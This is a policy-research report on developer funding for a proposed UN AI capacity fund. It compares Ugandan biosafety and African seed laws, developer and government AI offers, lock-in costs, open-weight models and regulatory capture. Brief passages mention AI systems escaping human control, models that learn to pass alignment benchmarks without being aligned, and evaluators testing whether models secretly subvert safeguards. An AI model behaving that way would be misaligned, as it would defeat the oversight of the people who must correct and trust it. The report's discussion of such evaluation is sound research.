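Uganda had a body to set biosafety rules long before PBS arrived. Its science council set up a National Biosafety Committee in 1996, after researchers applied to test a GM growth hormone in cattle and an experimental HIV vaccine in people. The UN Environment Programme and the Global Environment Facility, an international fund, then supported a national biosafety plan. USAID strengthened this existing system. Its separate award for Uganda totaled $2.4 million between 2004 and early 2013, or about $285,000 a year.

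Zawedde, Kwehangana and colleagues (2025) report in *Uganda’s evolving national biosafety system* that by the end of 2024 the science council had received about 25 applications, and the committee had approved more than 20 field trials and other studies. Over 1,000 scientists, officials and policymakers had received training through foreign and regional partnerships. The high approval rate could mean that the committee was lenient or that only well-prepared teams applied. Zawedde and colleagues helped to build the system, and the science council paid for part of their research.

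Nobody in Uganda can yet grow a GM crop commercially. The government introduced a biosafety bill in 2013, and Potter found that outside groups were doing most of the technical and public relations work on it. Parliament passed the bill in October 2017, but President Yoweri Museveni refused to sign it. He worried about the loss of native crop varieties, the rights of the communities that had developed them, and who would pay if something went wrong.

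Uganda's parliament passed a revised version of the bill in November 2018 that was tougher on companies. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Question of liability* (2019), supporters of GM crops objected that anyone holding the patent on a GM product would be presumed guilty if the product seemed to have caused harm. The site, which favours GM crops, pointed out that public institutes and universities do Uganda's GM crop research. Like Monsanto, they might have faced this risk.

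African campaigners took the opposite view. Their statement, published as GRAIN's *Seeds of Neo-Colonialism*, accused the GM lobby of trying to strip out strict liability, under which a product's maker pays for harm even without proof of carelessness. Museveni sided with the campaigners in August 2019, when he again refused to sign. He wrote that makers of GM products must "accept strict liability in case the product does cause harm", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2019). He also wanted GM products labelled and a way to keep them apart from other crops.

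Parliament could have overruled him with the votes of two-thirds of all its members, but its term ended without a vote. ABNE had meanwhile helped Ugandan officials prepare regulations to implement the act. The government restarted the drafting in 2022, and in October 2025 Zawedde and colleagues were still waiting for a formal bill.

Foreign money went to both sides. Genetic Literacy Project's *Ugandan researchers hit the road to battle anti-GMO propaganda* reports that PELUM Uganda, a network critical of GM crops, got more than 80 per cent of its budget from European donors in 2016. The president's refusals were therefore not simply a victory of local opinion over foreign lobbying.

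The figures show that paying for a regulator's training in Uganda did not secure the law the funder wanted. Kenya's separate USAID awards for PBS came to less than half of Uganda's, but Kenya passed a biosafety act in 2009 and has since approved GM cotton, maize and cassava. IFPRI's *Program for Biosafety Systems* (2017) credits PBS with having "helped catalyze" Nigeria's 2015 biosafety law. National politics seems to have mattered more than the size of the grant, although the figures leave out what PBS spent from its central budget.

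The programmes may have had more influence over the rules that never went to parliament. Uganda still runs its field trials under guidelines and operating procedures that PBS played a large part in writing. Technical documents like these probably get less political scrutiny than a bill, which a president can refuse to sign.

### Seed laws alongside investment

The G8 governments launched the New Alliance for Food Security and Nutrition in May 2012 to attract private investment to African farming, and ten countries had joined by 2013. Each signed an agreement listing the laws and policies its government would change, the aid donors would give and the investments companies intended to make.

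De Schutter (2015) reviewed the scheme for the European Parliament in *The New Alliance for Food Security and Nutrition in Africa*. The figures below come from that study, which took most of them from the New Alliance's own progress report.

| Who pledged | Total pledge | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Ten African governments | 213 policy changes, 116 of them due by June 2014 | 25% of the 116 complete and progress on another 70% by the deadline |
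| Donors | $6.2 billion | $2.1 billion paid by June 2014, about 72% of what was due |
| 180 companies | $8 billion | About $1.1 billion invested by the end of 2013 |

Yara, a Norwegian fertiliser company, pledged $1.5 billion and Syngenta pledged $500 million, together a quarter of the companies' total. Both sell products that the new policies encouraged farmers to buy. Most of the other companies were more interested in buying crops from farmers than in selling to them.

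Many of the governments promised seed laws modelled on the UPOV convention, an international agreement that gives plant breeders exclusive rights over new varieties. To qualify, a variety must be new, distinct, uniform and stable. The rights encourage seed companies to sell in a country and to develop varieties that suit it. They are of little use to a farmer who grows a mixed local maize. Some of its plants ripen early and others survive a dry spell, which makes the crop resilient but not uniform enough to qualify.

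De Schutter worried most that if governments applied a similar test to the lists of seed that people may legally sell, farmers could lose the right to trade the local varieties that many of the poorest rely on. Of the ten agreements, only Senegal's mentioned rebuilding seed stocks, and the others promoted commercial seed without mentioning farmers' own seed systems. De Schutter accepted that the New Alliance's overall aim was sound and that commercial varieties can produce bigger harvests under the right conditions.

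The evidence doesn't show how far the companies' money caused the legal changes. Many of the promises were already in the countries' own farming plans. But companies said they needed some reforms, especially clearer land rights, before they would invest. Donors and companies had together pledged an average of $1.4 billion per country, so a government had good reason not to argue over a clause on seed.

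In 2015, De Schutter thought it was too early to judge the effects on farmers. The New Alliance estimated that company investments had reached 1.9 million smallholders, but it did not specify how they had reached about 806,000 of them. The argument over seed laws has since moved outside the New Alliance. In August 2026 Uganda, which never joined the New Alliance, began public consultations on a seed bill for the East African Community, and Witness Radio's *EAC Seed Bill* (2026) reports a debate over the rights of smallholders and the future of indigenous seed.

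### Does independence explain the difference?

| | Medicines and vaccines | GM crops in Uganda | New Alliance seed laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the rule | WHO, using standards its member governments had agreed | Ugandan officials and politicians, with help from PBS and ABNE | National governments, often following UPOV |
| Who paid | Unitaid, the Gates Foundation, other donors and manufacturers' fees | USAID, the Gates Foundation, UN bodies and Uganda itself | Donors and companies, which pledged aid and investment alongside the laws |
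| Who could refuse | WHO could reject a product, and countries could decline to register it | The president, unless two-thirds of parliament overruled him | Governments, which could stay out or fail to deliver |
| Result | Widely used standard with good evidence on quality | Working field trials but no biosafety law | Partial delivery and a continuing dispute |

The New Alliance is the clearest problem for the hypothesis. Governments modelled their seed rules on UPOV, which dates from 1961, so the scheme did not invent the standard. The standard was still contested because it served breeders better than it served farmers who save their own seed, which shows that a rule written outside the scheme can still be one-sided. The case is an imperfect test, since UPOV protects breeders' property and does not deal with safety.

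Whether safety rules are disputed may depend more on what they cover than on who wrote them. People around the world disagree about whether GM crops are safe and who should profit from them, but hardly anyone campaigns for lower standards for malaria tablets. Independent standards covered part of the problem in Uganda, whose 2011 guidelines on the safety of GM foods drew on the Codex Alimentarius, a set of food standards from the FAO and WHO. Eight years later, Museveni was still warning that GM products might do hidden harm to people's health.

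The organisation's goal also matters. WHO wants more good medicines to reach poor countries, but it can reject one company's HIV drug and approve another's. PBS worked in places with very few products to choose from. In Malawi, Potter expected only one new crop and advised PBS to encourage more developers to come, to give the regulators some practice. For a programme in that position, a rejection is a setback. An AI fund would create a similar conflict if it paid the same team to introduce a developer's model and to train the officials who decide whether to approve it.

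The evidence better fits a narrower hypothesis, that people are more likely to trust a safety rule when the organisation that sets it can reject a product without failing at its own job. Even this rests on only three cases, which also differed in subject, funders and aims.

Biosafety offers a fairer test of the critics' claim about tilted rules. The UN Environment Programme and the Global Environment Facility helped many developing countries draft biosafety rules, and their help did not come from a government that was promoting GM crops. Researchers could compare those drafts with the ones PBS supported, looking at what each required on liability, labelling and public consultation. If the PBS drafts were consistently weaker in countries with similar politics, the critics' claim would be much stronger.

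## What do AI developers already offer poorer countries, and does it tie them in?

Poorer countries can already get help with AI from developers, development banks, and the American and Chinese governments, so a UN fund would affect the terms of that help more than whether they get any. It is hard to tell how much anyone has spent, because many offers have no published value and most of the large figures are targets or investments in property that a company will own.

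These offers can tie a country to a developer, mostly because a ministry builds up software, skills and records around one product. Written restrictions matter less, except in the American export programme, which keeps Chinese companies and models out of the packages it promotes.

### What developers offer

In February 2026 Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum of understanding with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic promised to support the health ministry's work on cervical cancer, malaria and maternal deaths. Government software teams get Claude, training and API credits, which pay for their programs' requests to the model. The memorandum also confirmed a 2025 agreement that included 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators and a learning assistant for students in eight African countries.

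Anthropic did not announce a total value. If a licence would otherwise cost $20 a month, 2,000 licences would be worth $480,000 a year, or $1.44 million if they lasted all three years. The credits could be worth more or less than that. Split equally, the proposed UN fund would give each country $11 million to $33 million.

Sofi (2026), a public policy researcher, criticises the deal in *Anthropic is Becoming the Backbone of Rwanda's Government. But Who is Accountable?* The memorandum is non-binding, and nobody outside the two parties had to review it. Sofi asks who would answer to Rwandans if Anthropic retired the model, raised its prices or changed how it handled data. In its announcement, Anthropic doesn't say what the services will cost after the credits run out, or how a ministry could move to another supplier.

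Rwanda and Anthropic can each leave their non-binding memorandum without a legal penalty. Sofi thinks Rwanda is tied in more by the health ministry's routines and the developers' training. As a precedent, Sofi cites Huawei, which built about 70 per cent of Africa's 4G network and which some governments now find too costly and politically difficult to replace. But software is easier to replace than phone masts, and the memorandum was only a month old when Sofi wrote, so there was no evidence yet that Rwanda would struggle to leave.

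Sofi also accepts that Rwanda is making a calculated bet and will probably benefit. In *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation presents the memorandum as a way to align outside help with national priorities. Rwanda also has other resources, including a $200 million digital project that the World Bank and the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank are helping to fund.

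OpenAI for Countries is closer to an investment deal than to aid. OpenAI (2025) offered to help governments build data centres at home and to give their citizens a version of ChatGPT in their own language. OpenAI and local investors would put money into a fund for start-ups. Each country would also invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project, and thus in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI said it would coordinate the deals with the US government.

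The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was the first partner. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a deal in which Abu Dhabi gets a one-gigawatt computing cluster, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, and the UAE invests in Stargate sites in the United States. Few of the countries the UN fund is meant for could afford such a deal, and many lack reliable electricity.

OpenAI requires less of the partners in its education programme. Digital Watch's *Education for Countries programme signals OpenAI push into public education policy* lists the first eight as Estonia, Greece, Italy, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, and the UAE. OpenAI added Singapore in May (OpenAI, 2026). None of the nine is among the least developed countries.

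OpenAI usually trains teachers first and then introduces ChatGPT to high school students through small pilots. This approach is cautious, but it also means that when a ministry chooses a system to buy for the whole country, its teachers will already know ChatGPT and may hold certificates from OpenAI's programme.

Rich governments get discounts as well. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) describes an agreement with the US General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government. Under it, federal, state, local and tribal bodies pay nothing for licences that normally cost $15 per user per month, and pay half price for usage. For an agency with 10,000 users, the free licences are worth $1.8 million a year. A poorer country therefore can't assume that a discount is special treatment. A fund could ask for the same terms for all its recipients.

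Google and Microsoft have announced larger sums, though neither was a grant to a government. In September 2024 Google announced a $120 million fund for AI education and training around the world. In May 2024 Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company, announced a $1 billion package for Kenya that included a data centre running on geothermal power. The data centre could bring jobs and faster service, but the Kenyan government would be a customer rather than the owner.

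### Joint ventures with public money

Current AI is the closest existing model for a fund that mixes company and public money. It started at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million in commitments from backers including the French government, several foundations, Google and Salesforce. Its target was $2.5 billion over five years. Unlike a fund that pays for government services, it supports public-interest projects such as open data sets and tools. Researchers could still learn a lot by checking whether its grants favour work that Google or Salesforce can use.

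The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme (UNDP) began the AI 10 Billion Initiative in February 2026. It is named for its target of $10 billion over a decade. UNDP (2026) describes the aim as "orchestrating" $1 billion a year, mostly by getting governments, development banks and private investors to back the same projects. The two organisations plan to study each country's opportunities, get projects ready for finance, and then bring investors together. They will start with five countries and expand to 20 by the end of 2027.

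If the initiative reached its target and divided the money equally among 20 countries, each would get $50 million a year. That is more than each would get from an equal share of the UN fund over its whole first phase. However, much of the money would be loans or investments intended to earn a return, and UNDP was still inviting investors to join in October 2026.

The initiative also shows how a company could gain influence without contributing to a pooled fund, by choosing which of the prepared projects to finance. For example, it could back data centres but not training for regulators.

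### Packages from Washington and Beijing

The American AI Exports Program promotes groups of companies that together sell everything a country needs to use AI. Its terms are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026):

- Each group must offer hardware or cloud services, data systems, AI models, security and applications. A buyer may take only some of these.
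- An American company must lead the group.
- American content should make up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value, though the Commerce Department can make exceptions.
- American people or companies must normally own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the AI model.
- The group can't include any company, even a local installer, that is based in a "country of concern" such as China or has majority owners from one.

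The programme's stated aims include reducing "international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries", but not dependence on American technology. The International Trade Administration requires each group to describe its American content, security measures and foreign competitors, but not how a buyer could retrieve its data or change supplier. Training for local workers is optional.

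American officials promote the packages to foreign buyers, speed up reviews of export licences, and refer projects to federal lenders, but the programme doesn't guarantee any money. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). In November 2026 the Commerce Department picked the first 33 groups and renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). One group, led by Salesforce, sells AI agents that run on the company's own cloud system, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). Since 30 November companies have also been able to seek support for single deals without offering the full package.

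The AI Exports Program may do little to increase poorer countries' AI capacity or their dependence, because most of its deals might have happened without it. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the government to use it for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway.

China has put more emphasis on a new international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set it up in Shanghai, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) reports that the founders include ten African and 12 Asian countries. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's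 *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

WAICO is an organisation of governments. Its council makes decisions and a secretariat carries them out, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026). This gives developers a less direct route to influence than a seat on a fund's committee would, although China's government could promote Chinese companies.

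The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars over five years. He also promised regional centres for AI applications and help for 30 countries to use a Chinese weather-warning system. Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) gives no funding figure for these offers. If 100 countries shared the training places equally, each would get ten a year, enough to help a small regulator but not to change a country's whole civil service.

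Countries can try to get better terms from the United States or China by threatening to choose the other. American officials look more favourably on packages for markets where US support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. A government with a serious Chinese offer may therefore get more attention from Washington. This advantage is greatest before the government builds its services around either country's technology.

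### How a free service becomes hard to leave

Suppose a health ministry has built an AI system with free credits from one developer, and the credits are about to run out. A rival would charge $6 million a year for an equivalent service, and switching to it would have a one-time cost of $4 million. The invented figures below show how that switching cost could arise.

| Cost of moving | How it arises | Amount |
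|---|---|---|
| Stored data | Transferring 500 terabytes at 9 cents a gigabyte | $45,000 |
| Software | Rewriting and testing programs that use the old developer's interfaces | $1,455,000 |
| Staff | Retraining 5,000 people at $200 each | $1,000,000 |
| Overlap | Paying the rival for three months while the old system is still running | $1,500,000 |

The cost of moving software to another developer depends on how the ministry has used the system. A program that only sends a question to a model and displays the answer is fairly easy to move, because many developers accept requests in a similar format. One that relies on a developer's own tools for searching documents or managing AI agents may need extensive rewriting. If the ministry has adapted a closed model to a local language, it can take its training examples elsewhere but usually can't take the adapted model.

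Over two years the rival would cost $16 million: $12 million in fees and $4 million for the move. The present developer can therefore charge up to $8 million a year, a third more than the rival, before the ministry would save money by leaving. In general:

highest price = rival's yearly price + (switching cost ÷ years the ministry plans ahead)

A ministry that planned four years ahead would leave if the price rose above $7 million a year. One that planned only for its next two-year budget could keep paying $8 million a year, because at each renewal moving would seem no cheaper than staying. After six years it would have paid $48 million, compared with $40 million if it had moved at the start.

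Several things could keep the price below that ceiling. The developer may not want other governments to see it overcharge a poor country, and the rival might offer to pay for the move to win the contract. AI can also write much of the new software. If that halved the software cost in the example, the two-year ceiling would fall to about $7.6 million.

A country may also benefit overall despite being tied in. If the developer gave the ministry $10 million of services it needed and then overcharged it by $2 million a year for two years, the ministry would still be $6 million better off. The deal is worse when the ministry would never have paid for the free service, or when the overcharging lasts longer than officials expected.

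The best evidence on switching between suppliers comes from a cloud services inquiry that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the United Kingdom's competition regulator, completed in July 2025. Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 per cent of a market worth £10.5 billion in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025). The CMA linked their dominance partly to technical and commercial barriers to switching, including egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud. The inquiry recommended that the regulator consider using stronger powers over both companies, according to the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation*.

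The CMA took a softer approach, accepting non-binding commitments from both companies in March 2026 to address egress fees and make their services work better with competitors' products, as Tech Policy Press reports. It also planned to open an investigation into Microsoft's business software in May, but not one into Amazon, according to Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft*.

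Smaller cloud companies also told the inquiry that the largest providers had unfair access to politicians and senior civil servants. These smaller companies have a commercial interest in complaining, but their complaint suggests that a developer might gain access to a government by selling to it, whether or not the developer had a seat on a fund.

Some of the changes cover only British customers. The Stack reports that Microsoft had already abolished egress fees worldwide for customers switching clouds, and then extended the free transfers for UK customers. AWS added its new terms in a UK addendum. A health ministry in Malawi can't assume it will get the same terms, and it has much less power than the British regulator to demand them.

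Free data transfers would save the ministry in the example only $45,000 of the $4 million, which lowers the two-year price ceiling by $22,500 a year. They would help more if the ministry used two clouds at once and kept moving data between them. Making services work together could save the ministry more than free transfers would, because less of its software would need rewriting.

The CMA studied cloud services in a rich country rather than AI in poorer countries' ministries, but many AI services run on the same clouds. A ministry with few engineers would probably find it harder to switch providers than a large British company would. It may also have few alternatives, since American and Chinese sites have roughly nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. A data centre inside a country gives its government more power to regulate the owner, but not necessarily the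 ability to run the centre if the owner leaves.

### How AI differs from vaccines and seeds

The health and farming cases are imperfect guides to dependence on AI because the products differ in how easily a country can replace them.

| | Vaccines | Seeds | AI services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | Sometimes only one or two for years | Many seed sellers, but few owners of some useful genes | Several makers of strong models, but fewer large cloud companies |
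| Cost of an extra unit | Often a dollar or more to make each dose | Low, but growers must produce seed every season | Almost nothing to copy a model, but each use needs computing power |
| How soon the product goes out of date | Often a decade or more | Usually several years | Often months for a leading model |
| Substitutes | Another approved vaccine, if its maker has enough doses | Older varieties or a different gene | Another model, including one the country can run itself |

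Having several suppliers should make countries that use AI less dependent than buyers of pneumonia vaccine were when only Pfizer and GSK could supply it. A new vaccine maker may need years to build a factory and get approval, while an AI developer with spare computing power can start serving another country within days. The country's ministry still has to test the system and train its staff.

However, countries can't stockpile an online AI service as they can a vaccine. If a developer cuts off access to its model, a ministry service that relies on it stops the same day unless another system is ready.

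Long contracts are risky for AI because models improve quickly. Gavi's ten-year contracts made sense for a vaccine that would stay useful for the whole term. A ministry with a ten-year contract for one AI model would soon be paying for something far behind the best available, unless the contract included newer models.

Replacing models quickly can also make it easier for a ministry to leave a developer. When a developer retires a model, even a ministry that stays has to test the new one and adjust its software. If staying costs $1 million in the earlier example, moving costs only $3 million more than staying, and the two-year price ceiling falls from $8 million to $7.5 million. A ministry could therefore time its contracts to compare suppliers whenever a major model is due to retire.

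### Can open-weight models act like generic medicines?

Open-weight models are AI models that anyone can download and run. The best are Chinese and some months behind the strongest closed models. Several companies can offer the same open-weight model on their own computers, so a country can switch hosts without switching models. Generic drug makers competed in a similar way to sell the Global Fund the same HIV medicine.

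A country can benefit from open-weight models even if it never uses one. Suppose the health ministry could run one for $3 million a year after spending $5 million on the move and the extra technical staff. Over two years this would cost $11 million, or $5.5 million a year. The current developer could then charge at most $5.5 million a year, instead of $8 million, before switching became cheaper. This works only if the open-weight model is good enough and the developer believes the ministry could run it.

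For many public services, a delay of some months may matter little, because a model that can answer farmers' questions or help a clerk find a form remains useful after a better one comes out. The delay matters more in computer security, where attackers may have the newer model. A local university can also adapt an open-weight model to a language that large developers have neglected, and the country can keep the result.

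The comparison with generics has limits. A generic contains the same active ingredient as the original drug, but an open-weight model is a different product from the closed model it replaces. It may give worse answers in a particular language or medical field, so the ministry has to repeat its tests. Countries also can't rely on developers to keep releasing open-weight models, although a developer can't take back copies that people have already downloaded.

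Running a large model is also expensive. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), as MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East notes alongside *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Even if each parameter took only half a byte, the model would fill 1.4 terabytes of memory. Holding it would take at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and processing users' requests would take more memory. Smaller models need far less equipment but are usually less capable.

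A country that can't afford this equipment would have to rent it, possibly from one of the cloud companies it wanted to leave. It would still depend on companies that own computing power, but not on the model's developer. It would also have more freedom than with a closed model, because it could move the open-weight model to another host.

Politics may also narrow the choice. Xi used his July speech to promote open AI for developing countries and criticise American export controls, according to *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The American export programme excludes Chinese open-weight models from its packages, but will accept models from most other countries if an American company deploys and supports them. A government could still download a Chinese model separately, but it would need its own staff or another company to run it.

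A global fund could make open-weight models more practical by paying for shared equipment. If 30 countries each ran their own copy of Kimi K3, they would need at least 540 of the chips in the example, and many would sit idle outside office hours. A regional pool of the kind proposed in Bridgetown could let several countries share a copy and pay for fewer chips. They would then depend on the host country, so they would need to agree on who gets access when demand is high and what happens if the host withdraws.

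## What would developer money do to safety norms in an AI capacity fund?

Developer money would probably most affect technical decisions that get little public attention, such as which tests a model has to pass and what outsiders can publish about the results. It would affect laws less, because a parliament has to debate them. The evidence is indirect because no AI fund exists yet. It comes from research on developers' influence over American AI policy and over science, and from the terms on which Anthropic and OpenAI let outsiders inspect their models in late 2026.

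### What a fund passes on besides money

A fund that helps a country use AI also influences what that country counts as safe. Some of this influence would be deliberate, since the UN's advisory body wanted the fund to promote common templates for governing AI. The table lists six things a fund could pass on, with invented examples of how a developer's preferences might change them.

| What the fund passes on | How a developer's preferences could enter | What a shift would look like |
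|---|---|---|
| Training for regulators | Company engineers write and teach the course | Trainees can run the developer's tools but have never designed a test or practised refusing a product |
| Template laws that countries can adapt | Company lawyers comment on early drafts | Liability for harm moves from the developer to the clinic or ministry |
| Purchasing terms | The fund copies a donor's standard contract | Buyers need the developer's consent to publish test results |
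| Test suites | A developer donates its own tests | Most questions are in English or cover risks the developer already handles well |
| Incident reporting | A developer supplies the form or the software | Clinics report only confirmed injuries, or tell the developer before the regulator |
| Choice of risks to study | A developer earmarks research grants | Researchers do more work on unreleased models and less on mistakes in clinics and schools |

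A developer could cause any of these shifts without meaning to. It may donate tests that are mostly in English simply because it wrote them for American customers. Suppose a fund gives 30 health ministries a donated suite of 1,000 medical questions, 950 in English and 50 in Swahili, and sets the pass mark at 95 per cent. A model gets 98 per cent of the English questions right and 70 per cent of the Swahili ones:

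- On the donated suite it gets 931 + 35 = 966 right, or 96.6 per cent, and passes.
- On a suite with 500 questions in each language it gets 490 + 350 = 840 right, or 84 per cent, and fails.

Every question in the donated suite may be fair, but a minister who sees only the overall score has no reason to ask how the questions are split among languages.

The definition of an incident similarly affects what gets reported. Suppose a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose 200 times in a year and nurses catch 195 of the mistakes. A regulator that asks only about injuries will hear of five cases at most, while one that also asks about near misses could hear of all 200. A developer might prefer the narrower definition because the figures look less alarming, but overworked clinics might too, so its adoption would not prove that the developer had asked for it.

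Purchasing terms can stop countries from sharing what they find with each other. Malawi might find that a model gives unsafe advice in Chichewa, which is also spoken in Zambia. If both countries had signed a contract that required the supplier's consent before publication, Zambia might learn of the problem only when its own patients received unsafe advice.

### Why AI has no equivalent of WHO's list

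The Global Fund can refuse to buy a malaria drug that neither WHO nor a strict national regulator has approved. An AI fund would have no comparable authority to rely on. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that governments and companies disagree on the risks of AI, the safeguards it needs and who should set them. Before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the Secretary-General's proposed framework for managing AI risks as neither a treaty nor regulation. Countries could use it to build their own safety systems, but it would not specify which models a fund should buy.

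The science is also less settled. A laboratory can measure how much of the active ingredient a tablet contains, but there is no settled way to measure the risk that powerful AI systems escape human control, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developer intends, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the model to do well on them. Cotra therefore worries that talk of "auditing" developers goes further than the evidence supports. This is less of a problem for the everyday uses an AI fund would mostly pay for, since a competent regulator can already check, for example, whether a chatbot answering in Hausa gives the right dose of a common medicine.

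Developers have much of the expertise that such a regulator would need. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, argues that this makes AI especially prone to regulatory capture, because policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek help from companies with an interest in the answer. A policy brief from Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, points out that companies pay specialists more than regulators can, and that every common remedy has a drawback. For instance, a regulator can borrow staff from a company, but may then worry about their loyalties.

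The gap is wider in poorer countries. Gill said many countries could not test models developed elsewhere or prepare for incidents such as security breaches. According to Global Issues, he cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. A developer that trained such a team in a country with none would help that country, but it would also be teaching the team what to look for.

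### What research shows about developers' influence

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), 17 experts described how industry influenced American policy on general-purpose AI. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss. Thirteen named advocacy, ten named influence through academic research, and nine named the management of information. Seven mentioned the industry's high status, and seven mentioned influence through the media.

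The experts feared that capture would leave AI with no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that overemphasized some goals. The last would be the hardest to notice in an AI fund, since a country could have strict rules that still miss the failures affecting its own people. The interviews are good evidence of what informed people worried about in 2024, but they do not measure how much companies changed any policy.

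*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of the worry about information. When an American federal agency plans a rule, it usually has to invite and consider public comments. Companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can match. The researchers collected comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten agencies, kept 2,664 of the more substantial ones, and used AI models to extract the sources each one cited.

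The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture an agency. In comments of the same length, universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources than businesses did. All groups often cited their own work, but a small number of organisations produced more than half of these self-citations.

That tempers the more sweeping claims about capture, but it covers only public filings. Companies may influence officials in private meetings, and a comment with few citations can still be persuasive. Tran and colleagues cite earlier research that found businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. The United States also has hundreds of universities and campaign groups that can answer a company's arguments, whereas a small island state that asked for comments on rules for medical chatbots might get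 its only detailed reply from a company selling one.

The research that developers publish shows which risks they choose to study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability by five leading AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies increasingly concentrated on work that comes before a model's release, such as alignment and testing, and paid less attention than before to problems in use, such as bias. The paper also found significant gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation and hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

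Developers have good reasons to study their models before release, when they can still change them, but problems that arise after release are neglected. Most countries in an AI fund would be using models developed by others, so these are the problems they are most likely to meet. Outside researchers cannot easily study these problems, because the companies hold the data on how people use their products. If developers also paid for a fund's research programme, the fund could repeat their priorities instead of correcting them.

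Company money may also affect what other researchers read. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Papers with industry funding had more influence, measured by citations, and increasingly cited other industry-funded papers. This could mean company money steers the field, or that companies fund strong researchers in subjects that are already popular. The data also stop before most of the present boom.

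*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the opposing case that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that schools, doctors, lawyers and media companies may also want to sway an AI regulator because AI threatens their income. The paper uses this argument against having one central regulator, but it also applies to a fund. A fund that kept developers out would still have advisers with interests of their own. A teachers' union, for example, might want the fund to find AI tutors unsafe, though unlike developers, the union would not be supplying the tests.

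### Developers that pay for safety work

Developers already finance safety research by people outside their companies. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched an AI Safety Fund with several charitable donors. The fund began with more than $10 million and focused on testing advanced models for dangerous capabilities. Pooling the money makes it harder for one company to punish a researcher for a result it dislikes. Pooling does less to widen the choice of topics, because the companies build similar products and worry about similar risks.

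The sums have since grown. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a deal under which Accenture, a consulting firm, will evaluate Anthropic's models and test their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share alone would equal the low end of the UN's range for the whole AI fund. By comparison, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

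According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluations but has said that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, which should make it easier for Accenture to report bad news. But it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in customers trusting AI. A small evaluator with one big client and no AI products to sell would not have that interest, but it would have much more to lose if the client left.

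### Who can edit the evaluators' reports?

The studies of drug trials described earlier suggest that control over publication can matter more than the quality of the tests. Several developers have now had to decide how much control to keep. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out narrower arrangements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research lab; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds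 Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes others.

| Evaluator | Task | What the developer controls | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, by a team of six | Redactions, but it has no veto | Its conclusions, and whether redactions affected them |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert safeguards; six people for four months | Redactions, and which staff Apollo can freely talk to | Its conclusions, but staff remarks only if OpenAI confirms them or Apollo can establish them another way |
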